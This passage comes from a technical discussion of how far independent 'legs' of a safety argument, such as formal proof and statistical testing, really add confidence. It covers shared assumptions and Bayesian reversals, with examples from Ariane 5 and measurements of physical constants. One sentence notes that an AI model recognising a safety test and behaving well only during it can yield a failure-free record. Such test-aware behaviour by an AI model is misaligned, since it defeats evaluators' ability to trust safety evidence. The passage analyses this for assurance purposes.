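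Bloomfield and Littlewood leave open whether such models could help engineers choose between collecting more evidence and reducing doubt about assumptions. They do not make the comparison, but their formulas allow it. An engineer who has 81% confidence after 2,302 failure-free demands could run the same number again. Doing so in the original campaign would raise confidence to 89.1%. A second campaign would also raise it to 89.1% if its assumptions were independent, but only to 85.5% if r = 0.05. At this stage, more of the same evidence is at least as good as a second leg.

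With a larger budget, the second leg is clearly better. A single campaign of 9,206 demands gives just under 90% confidence, while two campaigns of 4,603 demands each, with independent assumptions, give 98%. The single campaign almost eliminates evidence doubt but does not reduce the 10% chance that its oracle or simulator was wrong.

### A proof leg and a testing leg

Bloomfield and Littlewood's other example combines a testing leg with a formal proof. They treat the proof as conclusive if the specification is right, so the proof leg has no evidence doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The tests alone give 81%, as before.

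With both legs, the claim can be false only if the specification is wrong. If the assumptions of the tests hold in that case, a doubt of α remains; if they fail too, the formula treats the claim as false. For equal assumption doubts, only the specification is wrong with probability p − r, so

doubt ≤ α(p − r) + r.

If the assumptions are independent, r is 0.01 and doubt is at most 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019. Confidence is therefore at least 98.1%, compared with 89.1% for two testing legs. It is higher because a valid proof leaves no doubt, while a valid test campaign still leaves 10%.

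Bloomfield and Littlewood give a figure only for the case where the assumptions are independent, although they think it is unreasonable to claim independence naively. Engineers who discovered that their tests did not represent real operation would have reason to think they "do not understand things well", and so to doubt the specification too.

The effect of such a link can be calculated with a correlation ρ between the two assumptions being false. This extension is not in Bloomfield and Littlewood's paper. The correlation is 0 if the assumptions are independent and 1 if they are always false together, and for equal assumption doubts

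r = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With α and p both at 0.1, doubt is at most 0.019 + 0.081ρ:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the tests' assumptions are false if the specification is wrong | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 98.1% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | about 94% |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the tests' assumptions are false in 55% of the cases where the specification is wrong, but in only 5% of those where it is right. Such a correlation might be realistic if the same engineers wrote the specification and designed the oracle. Both legs together leave about 6% doubt, compared with 10% for the proof alone. The tests are still worth running, but an assessor who assumed independence would put the doubt at 1.9%, less than a third of what it should be. Even a correlation of 0.23 doubles the doubt that independence would give, and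 at a correlation of 1 the tests add nothing to the proof.

In Littlewood and Wright's model, a second leg also added less confidence as the correctness of the specification and the correctness of the oracle became more closely linked.

### Negative dependence

Two assumptions can fail together even less often than independent ones would, if one being false makes the other more likely to be true. Bloomfield and Littlewood borrow this idea from software design, where engineers sometimes require two teams to use different methods in the hope that their programs will fail on different demands.

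Suppose nobody is sure how long a valve takes to close. One test campaign is valid if the valve takes less than two seconds, and another is valid if it takes more than one second. Either assumption may be wrong, but not both, so r is zero. If the same were true of the proof and the tests in the earlier example, confidence would rise from 98.1% to 99%. For two testing legs, it would rise from 89.1% to 90%. Most of the benefit comes from making the assumptions independent.

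Bloomfield and Littlewood expect negative dependence to require more evidence. To make sure that the assumptions rarely fail together, engineers have to assume less in each leg, which normally means they need more evidence to reach the same confidence. In the valve example, engineers who assumed a closing time of exactly 1.5 seconds could use that setting for the whole campaign, but if they assume only that the valve takes less than two seconds, they have to cover the whole range. If they divide that range into ten settings and want the same 99% confidence whichever is right, they need 4,603 failure-free demands at each, or 46,030 in all.

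There is some evidence that methods of finding faults can be negatively dependent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed an experiment with two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters planted eight faults in each program and had computer science students look for them. After some exclusions, the results covered 27 students who checked the code and 36 who tested the programs. In the second program, the average fault escaped 44.0% of the checkers and 49.3% of the testers. If the two methods had missed faults independently, 21.7% of faults would have escaped both. The figure the researchers calculated from the results for each fault was lower, at 17.9%, because the methods tended to miss different faults. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another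 escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers.

In the first program, the same two methods had a slight positive dependence, with 19.9% of faults escaping both instead of the 19.4% expected under independence. A figure measured on one program may therefore not apply to another. The researchers could measure the dependence only because they had planted the faults and knew where they were, which an assessor deciding whether a specification and an oracle are both wrong does not know.

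### Which figures can be estimated

Bishop and colleagues point out that the evidence doubt α is easy to calculate for a testing leg because, if the assumptions hold, it depends only on the claim and the number of failure-free demands. It is much less certain for a design review, where no comparable formula turns the findings into a probability.

The assumption doubt p usually has to come from expert judgement. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, conjectures that this doubt is harder to deal with than weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby have assessors or subject experts estimate the probability of each assumption, and note that some estimates can draw on historical data, such as how often sensors have failed. The specification for a new protection system, however, has no failure history.

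Experts may also be too sure of themselves. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study showing that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light overstated the accuracy of their results for more than a century, despite working in many separate laboratories. If an assessor puts p at 1% when it should be 5%, further tests in the same leg may never reveal the error.

The problem is similar for claims about AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even in the lowest-level claims of a safety case, especially those that require judgements about the future. It mentions that using several diverse sub-arguments might help, but this would require an estimate of how far their errors are linked.

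The joint doubt r is the hardest of the three to estimate. The closest data are about pairs of programs, not arguments, and Littlewood and Povyakalo call even those data "very thin on the ground" in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2012). They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which several people wrote programs for the same task. For 139 of 162 pairs, the results were consistent with the two programs failing together no more often than they would if their failures were independent. But the task was not comparable to a real safety system, and the programmers did not work under the conditions expected for building one.

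Littlewood and Povyakalo found that safety engineers were willing to say things like "I am 90% confident" that two systems would fail independently. The researchers consider such statements unrealistic, because exact independence is a single point on a range from never failing together to always failing together. They think it more reasonable to give a probability that the systems fail together no more often than independent systems would, and to assume the worst otherwise.

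The same method can be applied to legs, though Littlewood and Povyakalo do not do this. In the example of the proof and the tests, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that r is no greater than 0.01. In the remaining 10% of cases r could be as high as 0.1, since the two assumptions cannot both be false more often than either one is. The average of r is then at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019, and confidence in the claim is at least 97.3%. If the assessor is only 50% sure, that minimum falls to about 94%. Littlewood and Povyakalo expect that the hardest part of using their own model would be finding a believable value for this probability.

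Even these short formulas require several judgements, and a full safety case contains many more steps. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites earlier findings that the extra effort keeps practitioners from using quantitative methods. An assessor who has no time or basis for estimating r can use its upper limit, p. With the proof and the tests, that means claiming only the 90% confidence that the proof gives by itself.

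## When a favourable second leg lowers confidence

In the formulas so far, a successful second leg never lowers confidence. In Littlewood and Wright's model, the results can also change the doubt about an assumption. A second leg often raises confidence in this model too, but in some cases an assessor who already has clean test results becomes less confident on learning that the system has also passed verification.

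### How the specification joins the legs

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain quantity to those that depend directly on it, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. When an assessor learns one of them, such as a test result, the rules of probability give new values for the rest. Five quantities matter here:

| Quantity | Depends directly on |
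|---|---|
| Is the specification correct? | – |
| Is the oracle (the method of judging test responses) correct? | The specification |
| True pfd of the system | The specification |
| Does the system pass verification? | The specification and the pfd |
| Do the tests show any failures? | The oracle and the pfd |

A mistake in the specification can mislead both the verifiers and the oracle's designers, as in the earlier example where the same ten bad systems passed both legs. In this model, the mistake also tends to make the system more dangerous, because the developers worked from the same specification.

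An assessor has to reason from results to causes. A test campaign without failures suggests a low probability of failure on demand (pfd), but it also makes a faulty oracle somewhat more likely. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, and that in turn suggests a higher pfd. Confidence rises or falls depending on which inference is stronger.

Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every system passes verification if the specification is wrong, and that the tests never show a failure if the oracle is wrong. Even when the specification is correct, the verifiers may occasionally reject a system without faults or pass one with faults. Less cautiously, Littlewood and Wright assume that the test demands perfectly represent real ones. They consider only complete success in both legs, because the British nuclear industry would not accept a system that failed a test, regardless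 of the statistics.

### When the second leg helps

Littlewood and Wright give these results for the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, after 4,602 failure-free tests. The last three columns show the remaining doubt.

| Doubt about specification | Doubt about oracle | Joint assumption doubt (r) | Verification alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
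| 40% | 40% | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 60% | 60% | 42% | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| 35% | 50% | 10% | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |

Adding verification to the tests removes about a sixth of the doubt in the first example and even less in the third, where both assumptions are probably wrong to begin with.

The last example, which also assumes more accurate verifiers, is the most encouraging, since the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Littlewood and Wright call the example reasonably plausible. They describe the correctness of the specification and of the oracle as positively linked, but the probabilities they print imply a negative link. The oracle is wrong in 62% of the cases where the specification is right and in 29% of those where it is wrong. If the two were independent, r would be 17.5%, and the doubt remaining under their formula would be 6.9%. With a positive link as strong as the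 one they describe, r would be 25% and the remaining doubt 9.1%, so the second leg would remove about a quarter of the doubt.

Another of their examples isolates the effect of this link. It assumes that the verifiers never make a mistake when the specification is correct, and that there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The result can be followed with 1,000 imaginary systems:

- Of the 800 built to a correct specification, 400 have no faults and pass verification. The other 400 have faults, and the verifiers reject them all.
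- The 200 built to a wrong specification all pass. Of these, 59 have a pfd above 1 in 1,000.

If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the tests remove none of the 59, and the final doubt is 9.8% (59 of the 600 systems that pass both legs). If the oracle is still correct in those cases, the tests catch nearly all of the 59, and the final doubt is 0.022%. The doubt about the specification is 20% in both calculations, yet the final doubt differs by a factor of more than 400. Even if the oracle is wrong in only one fifth of the cases where the specification is wrong, the same formula gives 2.4%, about a hundred times the lower figure.

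### Two explanations for a clean record

A result raises confidence in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Clean test results usually meet this condition, but in one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%.

The assessor in this example is almost certain that the specification is correct, and in that case expects a pfd of around 1 in 2,500, which easily satisfies the claim of 1 in 1,000. But such a system should fail about seven times in 17,921 demands, so a record with no failures is surprising. The alternative explanation is that the oracle cannot recognise failures, and the assessor's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because the assessor believes that a wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, doubt about the specification also rises, from 0.4% to 33%.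 If the specification is wrong, the assessor expects the system to fail on roughly one demand in three.

A simpler example with 1,000 systems shows the same thing. Of these, 900 are good, with a pfd of 1 in 2,500, and 100 are bad, with a pfd of 1 in 100. The oracle works for 90 of the bad systems, but for the other 10 it is broken and accepts every response. After n tests, the systems that still have a clean record are about 900 × 0.9996ⁿ of the good ones, about 90 × 0.99ⁿ of the bad ones with a working oracle, and all 10 of the bad ones with a broken oracle.

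| Tests | Good systems with a clean record | Bad systems, working oracle | Bad systems, broken oracle | Confidence that a clean system is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 500 | 737 | 0.6 | 10 | 98.6% |
| 4,603 | 143 | 0 | 10 | 93.5% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 62% |

The first few hundred tests are useful because they expose nearly all the bad systems that testing can expose. After that, further tests mostly remove good systems, which fail occasionally, while the ten with a broken oracle remain. Littlewood and Wright found a much smaller decline in confidence in their more ordinary examples, when the number of tests became very large.

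One recorded failure in 4,603 tests would have been stronger evidence of safety than none. It would have shown that the oracle worked, and a bad system tested with a working oracle would almost certainly have failed many more times. An AI model that recognises a safety test and behaves well only during the test can likewise produce a record with no failures.

Successful verification can lower confidence for the same reason, even without any tests. In another example, confidence falls from 99.97% to 77.1%. The assessor is nearly certain that the specification is correct, but also thinks that hardly any system is free of faults. Of a million such systems, only about 955 would have a correct specification and pass verification. Another 284 would have a wrong specification, and all of them would pass. Therefore, 23% of the systems that pass have a wrong specification.

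### Adding verification to successful tests

These examples concern a single leg. Littlewood and Wright also looked for cases where each leg raises confidence when used alone, but both together give less confidence than one of them. They found this one:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

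Their explanation starts with the tests, which slightly increase doubt about the oracle and hence about the specification, raising the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.034% to 0.042%. But in their figures, the verification result raises that probability much more, to 3.7%. The assessor gave the system only a 1% chance of having no faults even if the specification was correct, so a successful verification makes a wrong specification look far more likely.

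Verification helps when there are no tests because most of the initial 20% doubt comes from the possibility that the developers built a bad system to a correct specification. The verifiers would almost certainly reject such a system, so a favourable verification rules it out. This removes much more doubt than the verification adds by raising suspicion about the specification. When the tests have already ruled out such a system, adding verification still raises that suspicion but brings very little of the benefit.

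A reversal can also happen with less unusual beliefs. Take the example where doubt about both the specification and the oracle is 20%, but suppose that they are always right or wrong together. Littlewood and Wright's formula then gives these numbers for 1,000 systems:

| Systems | At the start | After clean tests | After both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification and oracle, no faults | 400 | 400 | 360 |
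| Correct specification and oracle, some faults | 400 | 71 | 7 |
| Wrong specification and oracle, claim true | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| Wrong specification and oracle, claim false | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Total | 1,000 | 671 | 567 |
| Doubt about the claim | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

Nearly all of the 71 faulty systems that pass the tests have a pfd well below 1 in 1,000. The verifiers reject most of them because they contain faults, however harmless. The verifiers also mistakenly reject 40 systems with no faults. But they cannot reject any of the 59 dangerous systems, since these match the wrong specification. Dangerous systems therefore make up a larger share of those that remain.

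Littlewood and Wright noticed this reversal when the link between specification and oracle was very strong, and wondered whether such a strong link was plausible. With these beliefs, the break-even point in their formula comes when the oracle is wrong in about 70% of the cases in which the specification is wrong, a correlation of a little over 0.6. The correlation could easily be higher if engineers use the specification itself to decide which test responses are correct.

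Taken literally, the calculation also implies that failing verification should raise confidence in the claim. Of the 104 systems that pass the tests but fail verification, fewer than one falls short of the claim. The confidence an assessor expects to have after a result, averaged over the possible outcomes, equals the confidence before it, so if passing verification lowers confidence, failing must raise it. No regulator would license a system on those grounds, but the result shows a mismatch between verification, which looks for faults of any kind, and the claim, which concerns only how often the system fails.

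How much each leg adds to confidence depends on the order in which the legs are considered. Littlewood and Wright could not find a case where helpful tests lowered the confidence that a helpful verification had already given, and they conjecture that their model does not allow one. In one case they found, the tests added almost nothing, raising confidence from 67.02% with verification alone to 67.03% with both legs. The tests alone would have given 70.8%, so adding the verification to them would have lowered confidence.

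### How seriously to take the reversals

Littlewood and Wright claim only that these reversals can follow from a coherent set of beliefs, not that real assessors will meet them. They found several of the extreme examples by numerical search, and concede that some of the beliefs in them look unrealistic. In the case where confidence falls from 99.96% to 96.7%, the assessor is 99.97% sure of the specification before seeing any evidence, and also gives considerable weight to the possibility that the system fails almost every time.

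The cautious assumptions strengthen the effect, because a clean record is suspicious only if a broken test would hide practically every failure. In the example with 900 good systems, suppose the broken oracle still catches one failure in ten. A bad system would then show a failure about once in 1,000 tests and would have only a 1% chance of passing 4,603 of them. Confidence after passing those tests would be 99.9% instead of 93.5%.

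Some mistakes do hide every failure, though, such as leaving one type of emergency out of a specification that the oracle's designers also rely on. If that type makes up 1% of demands and the system always responds wrongly to it, the pfd is at least 1 in 100. An oracle that makes scattered errors is less worrying, because a long test campaign will probably expose a bad system anyway.

Some reversals also disappear if the claim is that the system has no faults that could ever make it fail. Such a system always produces a clean test record, so a clean record cannot count against the claim. In symbols,

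P(no failures possible | clean tests) = P(no failures possible) / P(clean tests),

which can't be smaller than P(no failures possible). Littlewood and Wright prove this for tests alone and for tests added to a successful verification. The same reasoning covers verification if the verifiers never reject a faultless system. Otherwise a reversal remains possible, though it need not happen. In the table of 1,000 systems, the verifiers do reject some faultless ones, yet a successful verification raises confidence that the system is faultless from 66% to 71%, while confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 falls. A second leg can therefore support the claim it was designed for and weaken another that appears to follow from it.

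Littlewood and Wright had expected two legs to behave like a pair of shutdown channels, which together are never less reliable than the better channel alone, and were surprised to find that a favourable second leg could lower confidence. They could explain these reversals only because they had worked through the algebra, so they warn engineers against trusting the output of Bayesian network software without understanding how the numbers arise.

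### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute over the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. One philosopher called it an "undeniable element of scientific methodology" in 1982, but Bovens and Hartmann (2002) gave counterexamples in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

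In one model, an instrument either reports correctly whether some consequence of a hypothesis holds or produces reports at random. The hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the consequence holds in 90% of cases if the hypothesis is true and in 10% if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise confidence in the hypothesis to 80%, while one positive report from each of two separate instruments raises it to only 77%.

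The single instrument does better because its second report is also evidence that it works. A broken instrument would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so the chance that the single instrument is working rises from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, the chance that each is working rises to only 46%.

Bovens and Hartmann show that repeating a test with the same instrument is better than using a separate one when the chance that an instrument is broken, multiplied by the chance that a broken one gives a negative report, is above one half, as it is here (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). This does little to weaken the case for a second safety leg, because a broken oracle in Littlewood and Wright's model never gives a negative report. The product is therefore zero, and a separate instrument is always better.

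The other counterexample is closer to the problem with clean test records. If one instrument checks two different consequences of a hypothesis, the second positive report can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This is most likely when the instrument is untrustworthy, tends to give positive reports when broken, and checks consequences that are uncommon even if the hypothesis is true. The second report then mainly suggests that the instrument reports everything as positive.

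Claveau (2013) objected to treating a broken instrument's reports as random. He instead assumed that it is biased and always gives the same answer. Two reports from one biased source therefore always agree, and the second adds nothing. Under this assumption, with the numbers from Bovens and Hartmann's first example, two reports from the same source give only 65% confidence, while two independent sources still give 77%. In his model, two fully independent sources are always better than one, but when sources are only partly independent, a little more independence can sometimes reduce confirmation.

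The exceptions in Claveau's model arise only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable, but Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found others with a source that was 75% likely to be reliable, so the exceptions are not limited to very poor evidence. In a medical version of their example, a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Each of two signs appears in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of healthy people. The laboratory that tests for both signs has a 75% chance of working properly and about an 8% chance of reporting every sample as positive. Otherwise, it reports every sample as negative.

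Of 1,000 sick people, 330 would test positive for the first sign, compared with 90 of 1,000 healthy people, so one positive result makes the disease 79% likely. For both signs, 164 sick people and 83 healthy people would test positive, so a second positive result lowers the probability to 67%. It falls because few sick people have both signs, while a laboratory that calls everything positive always reports both.

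Claveau and Grenier compared testing one consequence twice with testing two different ones, across the whole range of values their model allows. Testing the same consequence twice was better in 28% of that range when the tests shared a source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. Nobody knows how often each combination of values occurs in practice, so these percentages are not the chances of meeting such a case. They think the thesis still holds as a rule of thumb.

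Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, defended the thesis against Claveau's exceptions. Claveau's measure of partial independence gives some events negative probabilities, so Landes proposed a simpler one, under which more independence between sources always helps in Claveau's model. The new measure does not remove Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples, and Landes does not claim to have vindicated the thesis.

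Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allowed even reliable sources to make mistakes. Their unreliable sources lean towards positive reports, as a sponsored study might, but can still carry some information. The thesis also fails in this model when a positive report from the biased source is better evidence than one from the reliable source, which can happen if the reliable source misses most true cases. An assessor of a safety case would seldom expect a biased leg to be more informative than a reliable one, so the usual reason for seeking independent legs still largely holds despite this exception too.

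Bovens and Hartmann also prove that, in their model, a further positive report from a separate instrument always raises confidence, whether it concerns the same consequence or a different one. This result assumes that one instrument is no more likely to be broken when the other is. Formal proof and statistical testing do not satisfy this assumption if a mistake in the specification can make both unreliable, even though they look like separate instruments.

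## How separate legs come to share a weakness

Two legs can fail together because of a mistake in the specification, but they may also draw on the same records, people or software tools, and a bad result in one can invalidate the other. Legs can be dependent even when a reviewer compares them item by item and finds nothing in common.

### Shared assumptions

Every leg starts from a description of what the system must do and the conditions it will meet, so legs that use the same description share its errors. The study group led by Littlewood and colleagues concluded that errors made when engineers work out and write down these requirements generally have the most serious effects.

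In June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight with guidance units that ran software from the older Ariane 4. The programmers had left one number unprotected against overflow because they believed it would stay well within range, and on Ariane 4's trajectory it did. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large. The main unit and its identical back-up both shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. The official inquiry found that the companies involved had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification and that nobody had tested the units against it, so analysis and testing had the same gap.

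The shared assumption can be a single number. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan watched charged oil drops move through air and needed the viscosity of air to calculate the charge. The value he used was wrong, and 15 years later his result was found to be off by 0.6%, three times its stated uncertainty. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity would have made the same error, however careful they were. X-ray measurements, which did not need the viscosity of air, eventually displaced the oil-drop value, as Isaac notes in *Escape from Zanzibar*.

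### Shared evidence

Suppose a device has been in service for years and its operators keep a log of failures. One leg is an estimate of how often the device fails, based on the log. Another is the claim that the developers worked carefully, supported by the small number of fault reports from customers, which come from the same log. If the operators usually restart the device after a glitch without recording it, both legs look stronger than they should.

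Counting evidence twice also overstates its strength, even when the records are accurate. A run of 2,302 failure-free demands leaves an evidence doubt of 10% for a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. If two legs use this run and an assessor multiplies their doubts, the result is 1%. Reducing the doubt that far would take 4,603 failure-free demands, about twice as many as were run.

Such overlaps are hard to trace once results have passed through several reports. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared about 41,000 scientific measurements and excluded any that obviously depended on others. He still expected many dependencies to remain, because it is often unclear how published measurements are related.

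### Shared people and institutions

Analysts with the same training tend to overlook the same kinds of fault. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants a safety demonstration to include evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff, and describes the three as related. For example, if nobody on a project understands timing faults, the developers will probably introduce some and the testers will probably not look for them. A shared employer or deadline can have a similar effect, since staff on a late project may cut short both the tests and the analysis.

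People can also influence each other just by sharing results. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes early measurements of a magnetic property of the electron called the g-factor, whose correct value is about 2. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas expected to find 1, and reported 1.02. Around the same time the American physicist Barnett independently ran two sets of experiments and found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about their result, he repeated the experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. His new results appeared to support Einstein and de Haas's mistake, when his original ones would have been a useful check on it.

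### Shared tools

Engineers may use a plant simulator to decide how quickly the protection software must react, and later use the same simulator to generate emergencies for testing. If the simulated pressure rises too slowly, the specification will allow too much time and the tests will not reveal the mistake. A shared compiler can cause a similar problem when engineers write a second program to check the answers of the first. If the compiler gets one kind of arithmetic wrong, both programs may produce the same wrong answer.

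A case from Britain's National Physical Laboratory shows how a piece of equipment can undermine a check that involves several institutions. According to *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL* (2025), the laboratory's calibration service for high resistances had a small error for 14 years. National laboratories check each other by measuring the same object, which they send from one to the next. The comparison failed to reveal the error mainly because the object behaved unusually. The error would probably have stayed hidden anyway, because too few of the other laboratories could measure accurately enough. It was discovered only after a comparison with PTB, the German national laboratory, which used a different device and could calibrate it extremely accurately. The error was too small to matter to customers.

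### When one result refutes another leg

The result of one leg can also count directly against the other. For example, a test failure refutes a proof that the software has no faults, so an assessor can no longer rely on the proof when they would most like to.

The tests may still support the original claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Littlewood, a campaign with one failure and 6,635 successful demands still gives 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000. With only 4,603 demands, one failure would reduce that confidence to about 94%. The old proof may regain some value if there is good evidence that the engineers' correction worked, but the assessor should also ask how the proof missed the fault. The British nuclear rule requires a similar review of production when the independent team finds many faults.

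This kind of dependence is partly an advantage, because one leg can expose a mistake in the other. It does harm when an assessor assumes that the proof will still support the safety claim if the tests go badly.

A reviewer can look for each of these links with a different question:

| Possible link | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | If this statement about the plant is wrong, which legs still support the claim? |
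| Evidence | Which original record does this figure come from, and where else in the case does that record appear? |
| People and institutions | Who knew the result of the other leg before finishing this one, and who would lose by an unfavourable result? |
| Tools | Could one fault in this tool produce matching errors in both legs? |
| Results | What finding in this leg would make the other worthless? |

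These questions work best for links that somebody has written down. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, warns that implicit assumptions can be hard to detect and recommends spelling out the judgements behind a stated uncertainty so that others can review them.

### Dependence without a visible link

Even if a reviewer could answer every question perfectly, the legs might not be independent. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985, using the example of programs that separate teams write for the same task without any contact. Some demands are harder to handle correctly than others. If one team's program fails on a demand, that demand is more likely to be a hard one, so another team's program is more likely to fail on it too.

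Bloomfield and Littlewood think that the same reasoning applies to legs. Some systems are harder to understand than others. Let θ be the probability that a leg's assumptions are false for a system of a given difficulty, and suppose that, once the difficulty is known, the two legs go wrong independently. Both sets of assumptions are then false with probability θ². The assumption doubt p is the average of θ over all the systems that the assessor might be dealing with, and the joint assumption doubt r is the average of θ². By the definition of variance,

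r = p² + Var(θ).

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty varies between systems, and it is zero only if all systems are equally difficult. Otherwise r is larger than p², the value it would have if the assumptions were independent, even though only the system itself connects the two legs.

The effect can be large. Take the earlier example of a proof and a test campaign in which α and p are both 0.1, and suppose that one system in ten is hard to understand:

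| System | Share of systems | Chance that a given leg's assumptions are false | Chance that both legs' are | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | 5% | 0.25% | 99.3% |
| Hard to understand | 10% | 55% | 30.25% | 67% |
| Unknown | – | 10% | 3.25% | 96.1% |

An assessor who assumed independence would claim 98.1%, understating the doubt by half. Learning that the specification is wrong raises the chance that this is one of the hard systems from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the tests' assumptions are also false from 10% to 32.5%.

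The table also shows that the average can mislead. An assessor who knew the system's type would have either 99.3% confidence or only 67%, and would probably refuse to license the second type. Signs of difficulty, such as requirements that keep changing or engineers who disagree about how the plant behaves, are therefore evidence about both legs.

The formula treats the same systems as difficult for both legs. If the legs have different difficulties, the covariance between those difficulties replaces the variance. The covariance is smaller and can be negative. For example, a program with very many possible inputs may be hard to test thoroughly but easy to specify. But if nobody understands the plant well, both legs are likely to be weaker.

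### Agreement among physicists

Physicists who measure constants of nature have a well-understood subject, laboratories in many countries and a strong motive to correct each other. Henrion and Fischhoff used these physicists' published results to test how well scientists judge their own errors. They checked how often a new measurement of a constant fell far outside the range allowed by an earlier one. Their plot for the speed of light, reproduced in *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), covers measurements from 1875 to 1958.

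Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain the surprise index, which is the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times the old result's stated standard deviation. If the stated errors were right, the index would be about 2%. Henrion and Fischhoff found values between about 10% and 40%.

The 2% benchmark assumes that the new value's error is negligible. Bailey's much larger study allows for the errors of both measurements. If those errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one pair of measurements in a million would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The actual share was 2% in medical research, 2.4% in particle physics and about 8% for physical constants. It was highest, at 12%, in exercises where several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected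 answer or each other's results.

These figures show that scientists are overconfident, but they do not show that separate teams make the same mistake. In the notation used for legs, they suggest that people underestimate p. Blind laboratories that are each wrong in their own way will disagree, and the disagreement warns everybody that something is amiss. The history of the speed of light is more worrying because the laboratories agreed. Isaac gives these values, some of them corrected after publication; the last column compares them with the modern value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second:

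| Result | Value (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Error as a multiple of that uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

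The value that the physicist Raymond Birge recommended after reviewing all the early measurements was further off, relative to its stated uncertainty, than any of them. Most of the individual measurements were not especially bad. Combining measurements reduces the uncertainty only if their errors tend to cancel out, and these errors were all in the same direction. An assessor who multiplies the doubts about two legs likewise risks understating the combined doubt, because both legs may be wrong in the same way.

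Birge later wrote that eight results, from six investigators using four completely different methods, had agreed with each other twice as well as their stated errors implied. His explanation was that a new experiment usually gives strange results at first, so the investigator looks for sources of error and corrects them one by one until the result is close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" The remaining errors are those that happen to produce the expected answer. Using different methods does not protect against this if everyone knows what the answer is supposed to be.

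Birge did something similar. He obtained the uncertainty of 6 for the 1935 measurement by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. Had he used all the observations, the uncertainty would have been 13.3, and the error only 1.4 times that.

Some of the first people to notice the problem were using radar for navigation and surveying. During the Second World War, British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that the accepted speed of light produced systematic errors in their distances. They could remove most of these errors by using 299,787.6 km/s instead. Aslakson found a similar discrepancy while surveying land with American radar equipment.

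Henrion and Fischhoff also found one quantity for which the results were too close together. This was the ratio between the theoretical unit of electrical resistance and the version maintained by the US National Bureau of Standards, and experimenters knew it should be one. According to Jeng, the chance of such close agreement was 1 in 200, given the stated errors. Safety engineers are usually in the same position as these experimenters, because they know from the start that each leg is supposed to support the claim.

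### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod safety case

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and to question it less than evidence against them. It can give legs a shared weakness even if they share no data, tools or staff, because the people working on them all hope for the same conclusion. Engineers are following Birge's stopping rule if they investigate the test equipment whenever the software fails a test, but never when it passes.

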